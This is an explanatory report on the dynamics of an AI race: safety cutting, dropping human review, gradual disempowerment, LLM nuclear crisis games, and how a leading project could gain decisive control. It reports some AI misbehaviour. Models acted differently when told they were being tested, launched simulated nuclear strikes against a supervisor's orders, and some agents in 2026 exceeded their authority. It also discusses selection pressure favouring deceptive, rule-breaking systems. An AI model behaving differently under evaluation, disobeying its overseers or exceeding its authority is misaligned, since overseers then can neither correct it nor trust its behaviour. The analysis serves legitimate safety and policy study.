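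Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make the race as a whole more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if a single use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, both can wait while one state is behind, and they use the safer version if that state catches up.

Suppose engineers reduce the risk of a single use from 21% to 16%. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now use a technology they would otherwise have left alone. The engineers would have to cut the risk of a single use to about 5% to bring the chance of disaster back to about 4%. These figures are a best case, because they rest on the paper's assumption that the states always settle on the least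 dangerous of the stable outcomes available to them.

This is an argument only against small improvements in safety, and it is weaker when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so making it safer simply helps.

A leader can offer to share some technical discoveries with a frustrated laggard if the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When the rewards of being first are high, though, it holds only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

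There is some evidence that people behave like Stafford's laggards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that researchers have given to both people and language models, and covers the language models. In each round, a player chooses Safe to advance by 1 or Unsafe to advance by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Each Unsafe choice adds to a risk that falls on that player alone.

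In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), one Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe is enough to raise a player's result from 50 to 100. Human players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. A game with an imaginary disaster is weak evidence about what a government would do, but it suggests that a taste for risk is only part of why rivals cut safety.

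The evolutionary models of Han and his colleagues have a similar structure, but their players do not calculate. Instead, higher-earning strategies spread through the population. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2019), safe players take precautions that lower their payoff and advance at speed 1, while unsafe players skip the precautions and advance faster. A player that ignores safety bears the risk alone. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two safe players finish together and split the prize.

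Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is worth 1 for each round a race takes at safe speed. Ignoring the cost of precautions and any income earned along the way, two safe players earn 0.5 each per round. An unsafe player against a safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so it earns 1.5 per round, multiplied by its chance of escaping disaster, while the safe player gets none of the prize. Two unsafe players earn 0.75 each per round, multiplied by the same chance.

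- If the risk of disaster is below one third, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, and a rule that forced everyone to be safe would make the players worse off.
- If the risk is between one third and two thirds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If the risk is above two thirds, it is a trust dilemma.

As in the RAND model, the race changes from one dilemma to the other as the danger grows. The first result depends heavily on the assumption that only the unsafe player gets hurt. If a disaster could also kill bystanders, the players' interests alone would no longer be enough to decide whether to have the rule.

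### Rivals who can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finishing line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, pause, and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. After that, there is a constant risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Those lost profits are the only harm from the disaster that the firms care about.

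The model has two thresholds, which are simplest when the risk of disaster is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level. Suppose that a firm's own progress at top speed adds 20% a year to its profits, that a rival's progress at top speed takes away 10%, and that safety research moves at half the top speed. Profits then grow by 5% a year if both firms keep pace with safety research and by 10% if both race. Since racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, pacing together is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 5% a year.

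If the rival is going to race whatever happens, its progress does the same harm whether or not the leader slows down. By slowing to the safe pace, the leader would give up half of its own 20%, or 10 points, so it keeps racing unless the risk is above about 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Racing |
| About 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
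| Above about 10% | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

Between the two thresholds the firms are in something like a trust dilemma.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If the safe pace were nine tenths of top speed, they would be about 1% and 2%, because a firm that kept to it would give up very little. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' result, in which safer technology could tempt states to use it too soon. The two results are compatible because safety research here raises the speed at which firms can safely proceed, whereas in the earlier model it makes states less afraid of using the technology too soon.

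The later model also reverses the 2013 result about knowledge, because restraint is easier when firms show rivals their internal progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide their progress until they release a product. If progress stays hidden for a year and safety research halves a firm's speed, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth six months of top-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay before rivals notice can make pacing impossible to sustain.

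In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, so learning that the race is close can only lead it to cut more safety. Firms that can react to each other can make their own restraint conditional on a rival's, provided they can see what the rival is doing. Whether this works in practice depends on whether they would discover cheating early enough to catch up. If superintelligence came suddenly and decided the race, the 2013 model might be the better guide.

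Even when rivals can respond, more openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm is too slow to detect that the other has stopped, there is a stable outcome in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each has only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so both wait. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

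Both papers assume that the firms know how the risk depends on their technology and agree about it. In the example above, a firm that puts the danger at 2% a year will race, and one that puts it at 20% will want to pace. Even if two such firms could monitor each other perfectly, they could still disagree about whether the danger justified stopping.

### Does safety always slow a team down?

In the 2013 model, a team gives up some speed for every increase in safety. But a machine that doesn't do what its owner wants isn't much use, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams will want to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

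This is a stronger claim than saying that disasters are bad for whoever causes them. The 2013 model already assumes that much, since a team that causes a disaster gets 0, and teams still cut safety. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which the harm falls on the state that used the technology, and their main results held. As a real example, they mention the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The military kept flying the planes because it needed them.

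The stronger claim is that some precautions make a team faster, or at least don't slow it down. Suppose that the first 0.6 of safety doesn't slow a team down, because a machine without it wouldn't work well enough to win. No team then has a reason to go below 0.6. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose 0.8 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

How reassuring this is depends on which failures a team would notice before it won. A team will quickly notice if its system crashes or gives wrong answers, and will fix it out of self-interest. It has no such incentive to fix a system that does everything asked of it in testing but behaves differently once it has real power, because that fault does not slow the team down. If most of the danger comes from faults of this kind, self-interest provides only a small part of the safety needed, and the 2013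 result is nearly unchanged.

Racing can also reduce safety even when nobody skips a precaution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that AI is safe only while safety research stays ahead of capability, and notes that AI systems can help with that research. If rivals develop new systems twice as fast, each generation has half as long to help before more dangerous systems arrive. A company could compensate by putting twice as many systems to work on safety, but in a race it would also want the computing power this requires for building the next system.

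## How could competition move decisions from people to machines?

A competitor can save time by letting machines make decisions that people used to make. If the machines are usually right, it can seem sensible to each person to stop checking their decisions. An organisation could lose the practical ability to overrule its machines even though nobody chose that outcome.

### What an hour of review costs

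Suppose a machine decides in 1 minute and is right 90% of the time. Human review raises that to 95%, but the decision then takes 60 minutes. A wrong decision is worth nothing, while a right one is worth 1 if somebody acts on it at once and less the longer they wait.

If the value halves every 30 minutes, the unreviewed decision loses about 2% of its value in the minute it takes, so on average it is worth 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. The reviewed decision takes an hour, long enough for the value to halve twice, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24. If the value halves every 30 days instead, it barely falls in an hour, and the reviewed decision is worth more.

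| Value halves every | Worth without review | Worth with review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 24 hours | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 30 days | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The two options are equal when the value halves about every 12.6 hours. If it falls faster than that, skipping review pays.

The example so far assumes that a mistake gains nothing but does no harm. Suppose instead that a mistake does L times as much harm as an instant right decision does good. Skipping review raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 10%, which adds 0.05L to the expected damage. Even when the value of a right decision halves every 30 minutes, review is the better choice once L is above about 13.

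The pressure to delegate decisions to machines is strongest when a decision is urgent and a mistake is tolerable, such as when a company blocks a suspected cyberattack or changes a price. The pressure is weak for decisions that can wait a month, such as signing a treaty or ordering submarines.

That boundary can move as the machine improves. If the machine reaches 94% and reviewed decisions stay at 95%, skipping review is the better choice whenever an opportunity's value halves in less than about 2.7 days. Competition can also move the boundary, because opportunities disappear sooner when rivals can act faster.

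Suppose that every firm in a market reviews its decisions, and that opportunities lose half their value in 24 hours. Each firm gets a payoff of 0.92 with review and 0.90 without, so it keeps reviewing. Now suppose that so many firms stop reviewing that opportunities lose half their value in 30 minutes. The remaining firms now get 0.24 with review and 0.88 without, so they stop too. Every firm ends up with 0.88 instead of 0.92, and makes twice as many mistakes.

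This is a trust dilemma, since each firm prefers to review as long as the others do. But a firm whose machine is right 94% of the time would be the first to stop reviewing, even without fear of its rivals, because skipping review is already worth 0.94 to it. These firms risk worse decisions if they withhold permission for an hour, just as Cade's government did if it withheld data from its machine.

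Machines can also take over part of a decision that people make slowly. A finance minister may take a month over a budget, but if machines wrote the forecasts, costed the options and drafted the bill, the minister spends that month choosing among options that nobody has checked.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push people out of almost every kind of decision, urgent or not, because they are expensive as well as slow. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. A country that relied on people for defence or economic planning would fall behind countries that gave more power to AI.

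Governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order.

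If machines do the work, generate the taxable profits and staff the police, the state no longer depends on its citizens for these things. Strikes lose their force because nobody needs the strikers' labor. The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to its citizens.

One institution also can't easily make up for the failure of another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

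In this account, decisions can move to machines even if no machine disobeys or seeks power. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, and may end up unable to manage without the answers. In the extreme version, people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy because machines outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

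The early effects of automation might be reassuring. In one simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that nobody interrupts technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, identifies this assumption as one that such accounts share. People whose wages collapsed could still vote, and until automation was complete, others would still need some of their work. They could use both to slow automation down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist by spending their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Governments did restrict smoking, but it took them a long time.

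Retired people don't fit the theory well. They do little paid work, yet elected governments court them because they vote. People can evidently keep political power after they stop being economically useful, at least while humans rather than machines count the votes and staff the army.

Obedient machines might also help, because an owner could ask an AI system whether people were losing influence and what to do about it. But a firm that restored human oversight alone would still lose business, so the advice would be useful only if it led to a rule that bound every firm. Governments have made such rules before, such as limits on working hours, but rules that also bind rival countries are much harder to get.

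### Which machines would spread?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argues that competition subjects AI systems to natural selection. Natural selection needs variation, some inheritance, and traits that affect how often a thing gets copied. AI development has all three, because companies build many versions, make new systems out of old ones, and copy whatever serves them best. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that take over human work, deceive people when deception helps them, and gain power.

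Even a small advantage can make rule-breaking AI systems the majority if owners keep replacing their systems for long enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system in a hundred will break a rule when this helps its owner, and that in each round of replacement owners make 10% more copies of these systems than of others. Rule-breakers become the majority after 49 rounds, or about four years if firms replace their systems monthly. This can happen even if no owner wants most systems to break rules, as long as each owner prefers the system that made slightly more money.

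The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the selection of AI systems is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders can select for obedience, and AI companies have good reason to do the same because customers don't want a system that works against them. If buyers choose docile machines, a competitive market need not favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich do accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become a grave danger.

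Their reply is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines. It is less reassuring about rule-breaking that benefits the owner, because the owner may welcome it. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe, and a test may not reveal how a system behaves outside the test.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured one such difference. Chupilkin asked 20 language models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, public support, civilian casualties, military casualties and cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with an added sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

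That sentence cut average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, and willingness fell for all 20 models. In the plain version, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support affected the answers less.

Chupilkin cautions that this doesn't establish deception, and the sentence he added was far blunter than a sensible tester would use. Still, a defence ministry that chose the most peaceful model on a test like this might be choosing the one that reacts most strongly to being tested.

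### Handing over control and losing it

Unlike delegation, loss of control requires disobedience, but the terms vary between authors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" for the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is unintentional, involves many agents and has no single defining event.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models in 2025 and found models launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands in a simulated crisis. This was a loss of control, but the same launches would have been delegation if the supervisor had told the models to use their own judgment and left them unsupervised.

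The remedies also differ and can work against each other. Making a machine more obedient and reliable reduces the danger of losing control, but it also makes people more willing to stop checking its work, as with the firm whose machine was right 94% of the time. Requiring a person to approve every action limits delegation but gives little protection against a machine that misleads that person.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race creates pressure to build superintelligence before adequate control measures exist. The same pressure leaves less time to review what the machine does. Reviewers are among the people most likely to notice a machine exceeding its authority, as AI agents did several times in 2026. An organisation that has dismissed its reviewers may therefore discover the problem late, and may no longer employ anyone who can do the machine's job while engineers repair it.

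Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced systems with carefully designed inputs. In a crisis, leaders with little time and huge streams of AI-generated data might rely too heavily on a machine that an enemy had manipulated.

### Machines in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence of how well language models would handle a nuclear crisis if leaders let them. In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced what it intended to do, and was allowed to lie.

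At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. (The 95% figure has caused some confusion because both sides also engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the signalling.) No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

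The most important result for delegation is that GPT-5.2, the most cautious player, became aggressive when it faced a deadline, since shortage of time is the main reason to hand a decision to a machine. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models, and it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75% of its games. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

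The games also bear on what two machine-led powers would do to each other, a question Cade left open. A game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, so they suggest only that the answer may depend on the machine.

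Payne also built accidents into the games by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Payne counted the 46 accidents in his totals for the models' behaviour. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

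The objection is fair for those wars but much weaker for the other results. Accidents affected only about 7% of moves, and GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen a large nuclear campaign in one of the two games and a final nuclear warning in the other.

Models behaved much more mildly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models for one-off recommendations instead of having them play a game. Varying the country and wording turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

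Part of the gap between the two studies arises because players in Payne's games could use nuclear weapons on any turn, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games, if one turn didn't affect the next. However, GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of Payne's games. A model in a game also faces an opponent who hits back, and it can lose.

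Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn that such games provide evidence about language models but little about how human leaders would behave. They think the escalation probably comes from the training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If Panda and Reddie are right, better training texts might make the models more restrained, and officials might then be more willing to trust them.

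None of this is evidence that anyone will put a language model in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Payne writes that no one proposes it, and Jensen and colleagues oppose it.

### How much have people already handed over?

Armies use AI much closer to the decision to kill than these experiments might suggest. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. They knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

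If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each strike but had too little time to catch most of the mistakes, so a rule requiring human approval of every target would have made no difference.

Some military planning decisions could also move to machines. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that language models have shown potential to generate possible courses of action quickly. A commander who picks one of three machine-written plans still makes the final choice, but only among options the machine produced.

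The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so people could still overrule it. Anthropic also cautioned that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

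Even if the true figure were only half as large, it would be a big change in six months. It is also happening in research, which has the conditions that should lead to early delegation in the invented example: rivals are close behind, a late result is worth less, and most mistakes in an experiment do little harm. Those conditions don't hold for most of what governments do, so a similar rise in delegation is much less likely to follow soon in ministries.

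### Why leaders might refuse

Commanders and executives generally like being in charge, and few want their job reduced to approving a machine's suggestions. Courts and voters also hold them responsible for what goes wrong. A general who might have to explain why a system attacked a hospital has a strong personal reason to keep someone checking it.

Officers have another reason to keep decisions from machines when the systems are unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about their crisis scenarios five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who noticed this would be foolish to delegate anything important to such a system. But this discourages delegation only while the systems remain unreliable, and only if the officer asks the same question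 more than once.

The wish to stay in control can also lead rulers to delegate more to machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the state can control them, don't build power bases of their own, take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler who fears a coup might therefore replace generals with machines. The ruler would still make the largest decisions, but thousands of people would lose the ability to refuse orders.

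The clearest refusal to hand decisions to machines concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Both countries still appear to hold that position. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues counted them among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will remain in control, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The count excludes the other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel.

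Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They treat the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation may even be an advantage, because reducing human control can make nuclear threats more credible.

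The invented example helps explain why the commitment might hold for some countries and fail for others. A mistaken launch would be so disastrous that review should nearly always be worth the delay. But a government that expects an enemy strike to destroy its missiles within minutes also sees waiting as disastrous. Missiles hidden in submarines ease that pressure because they would still be there an hour later. A country without them has more reason to automate, regardless of what it has promised.

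The commitment also covers only the decision itself. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide. A president would still be keeping the commitment if he or she had ten minutes to choose and only a machine's account of what the radar had detected.

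## When would a lead in AI become rule over everyone else?

One country or company could use a lead in AI to rule the rest only if its rivals could neither catch up in time nor deter it. Machine control would not by itself create a single world authority, because every country could hand its decisions to machines and still be independent of the others.

### Routes to a singleton

In his 2005 note, Bostrom described several ways for the world to end up with one decision-making agency at the top:

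- Someone makes a breakthrough in AI, or in building things molecule by molecule, and uses the lead to keep everyone else from catching up.
- Political units go on growing, as they did from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies.
- Advanced societies come to share the same basic values, so that in effect they act as one.
- A moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can spot those who don't, joining is in everybody's interest.
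- States create an authority on purpose, because they can't solve problems such as arms races without one. A catastrophe might persuade them, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Only the first route requires someone to win the race. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, mainly because political units have been getting larger for so long. He also expected better surveillance, lie detection and communications to help, though he noted that cryptography could make central control harder.

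The trend is less steady than Bostrom's list suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. His remark that a singleton, once formed, could last forever may better support his opinion. If the world could never leave that state, even a tiny yearly chance of entering it would add up. With a 0.1% chance of a singleton forming each year, one would be more likely than not within 700 years, but the chance over the next 75 years would be only about 7%. So someone can agree with Bostrom about the long run and still doubt that a race will produce a singleton this century.

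### How far ahead would the leader have to be?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined the breakthrough route by asking when one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer begins with how long the *takeoff* lasts (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and how much time separates the first project from the second.

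He estimated the gap from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted during the Cold War. His figures are approximate.

| Technology | Gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| Putting a person in space | 1 month |
| Launching a satellite | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

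If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever overwhelmingly ahead. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

Two projects can have overlapping takeoffs and still differ greatly in capability. Suppose each takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI reaches what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, where it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it do. It then needs only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader gets there in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its own crossover. Bostrom thinks those three months would be enough to disable the competing project.

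The Cold War gaps are much better evidence of how long a lead might last than of what it would achieve. None of the six leads made its holder ruler of the world, even though the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is on the same path *L* months behind, the leader has had *L*/*d* more doublings and is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

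| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The same four-month lead could therefore be slight or huge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at about four months. At those rates, an AI system with a four-month lead could complete tasks about 1.5 to 2 times as long.

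The ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same as long as the doubling time does. The leader pulls away only if growth speeds up, as it would in an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence* gives a simple model in which the system's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. After the crossover, the AI's own work adds to everyone else's, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

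When the leader reaches the crossover, it is only about 1.2 times as capable as a follower four months behind on the same curve. When the leader is 1,000 times as capable as a system at the crossover, the follower is only about 6 times as capable as such a system. The ratio between them has grown to nearly 170, although the follower is still four months behind.

Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. It assumes that improvement gets easier as the system improves, and it produces infinite capability in month 18, so it must stop being accurate before then. If improvement gets harder instead, the gap could stay small.

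The arithmetic also leaves out much that matters in a real contest. A follower might steal the leader's system, which would erase the lead overnight. A leader might sabotage the follower, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes this possibility in its case for a decisive advantage. And a system that can complete tasks 16 times as long doesn't increase its owner's military strength by the same factor.

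Turning ability into power also takes time. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale suggests asking what materials any supposed route to domination needs, how long its user would need to control the superintelligence, and how others could counter it. A cyberweapon, for example, needs only a computer. If a missile shield takes two years to build, a rival four months behind would have the same AI for the last 20 months of construction and could use that time to work out how to get past the shield.

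### Will growth stay in one place?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to redesign itself could become overwhelmingly powerful, because each improvement would help it make the next. He pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from the brains of other apes gave one species control of the planet.

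Hanson thought ability comes mostly from many small innovations, which people make in different places and then trade or copy. Farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously, and the gains had spread across whole economies. He expected machine intelligence to do the same, with no single project outgrowing the rest of the world.

They disagreed about how much an AI would need from the outside world. Developments since then have favored Hanson's view in one respect, because building the leading systems took vast amounts of computing power and text, along with research from many laboratories. But people did most of that research, so we can't infer from it what will happen once machines do nearly all of it.

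In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's chapter, AI researcher Paul Christiano used figures to support the case for widespread growth. He considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce a modest share of world output, about an eighth at the time.

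Another commenter objected that a project could steal what it didn't produce, and that it would need to beat only the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

He allowed one important exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took everyone by surprise. But he saw little reason to think AI exceptional "short of rapid changes", so he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump was.

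Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) that even gradual progress could give one competitor a decisive advantage. He was answering people who often cited Christiano and who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors, constant copying, and coalitions to hold back any leader. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution never produced a single master, because power was always split among several nations that kept each other in check.

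The Industrial Revolution was also slow, but William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to pack a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. Each month of lead would then equal ten months of progress at the old rate. A four-month lead would equal 40 months, nearly as long as the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. A three-year lead would equal 30 years, which would be a large military advantage.

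But the army has to have the weapons, and the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe see a delay there. Their *Engines of Power* (2023) compares AI to electricity, which changed war through a whole economy of factories, machines and trained workers. A state could be first to invent such a technology and gain little until it had spread it widely. Katzke and Futerman cite this work to support their point that rivals could keep up with gradual progress.

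This is a strong objection to the idea that inventing superintelligence is like inventing a bomb, but it depends on people still doing most of the work of spreading the technology. If superintelligence could design and run factories and robots, the delay might be much shorter, though machines would still have to dig up metal and pour concrete.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might come to dominate the others without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, considers whether the leader in AI could grow to make up almost the entire world economy.

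If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow at the same steady rate, it will stay eight times as large. The essay argues that AGI would end this, because output could buy more machine workers, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. In the simplest version, without trade or copying, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ has size *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) at time *t*, where *k* sets the pace. A bigger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, so its relative lead widens.

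Suppose country A starts with 60% of world output and B has the other 40%. Under the formula, A's output becomes infinite on some future date. A's share of world output reaches 67% halfway to that date, 86% nine tenths of the way there, and 98% when 1% of the time remains. Physical limits would stop A's growth before its output became infinite, but B might already be economically irrelevant by then.

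A leading country would need more than half of world output to stay ahead if the others traded freely among themselves, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. A leader with a quarter, about what the United States has now, would fall behind. Forethought finds it plausible that a leader could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

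The leader would also hurt itself by cutting the others off, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if its economy were doubling every year, a temporary loss might seem small.

Copying is the least certain part of the essay's argument. American AI companies would earn most by selling their systems abroad, where most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are. German workers might use an American superintelligence to make better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Forethought thinks that would take a very large and well-coordinated effort, most likely by a group that had seized power, or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states through stricter controls on chip exports.

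An alliance that took the lead could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who saw this coming might refuse to abandon the 49 in the first place, unless they shared an ideology or could bind themselves never to split.

A single company would have less trouble coordinating, but it would have to grow very quickly. In the essay's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and keeps its monopoly on advanced AI for nine more months. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The author first thought this unlikely, expecting a doubling time closer to a year just after AGI, but later judged it more plausible if an explosion in software came first.

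All of this depends on explosive economic growth, which the essay acknowledges most economists don't expect. The essay also sets aside what other countries would do as they saw themselves becoming irrelevant. A country whose share of world output had fallen to 2% could still use its army or nuclear weapons.

### What short leads show

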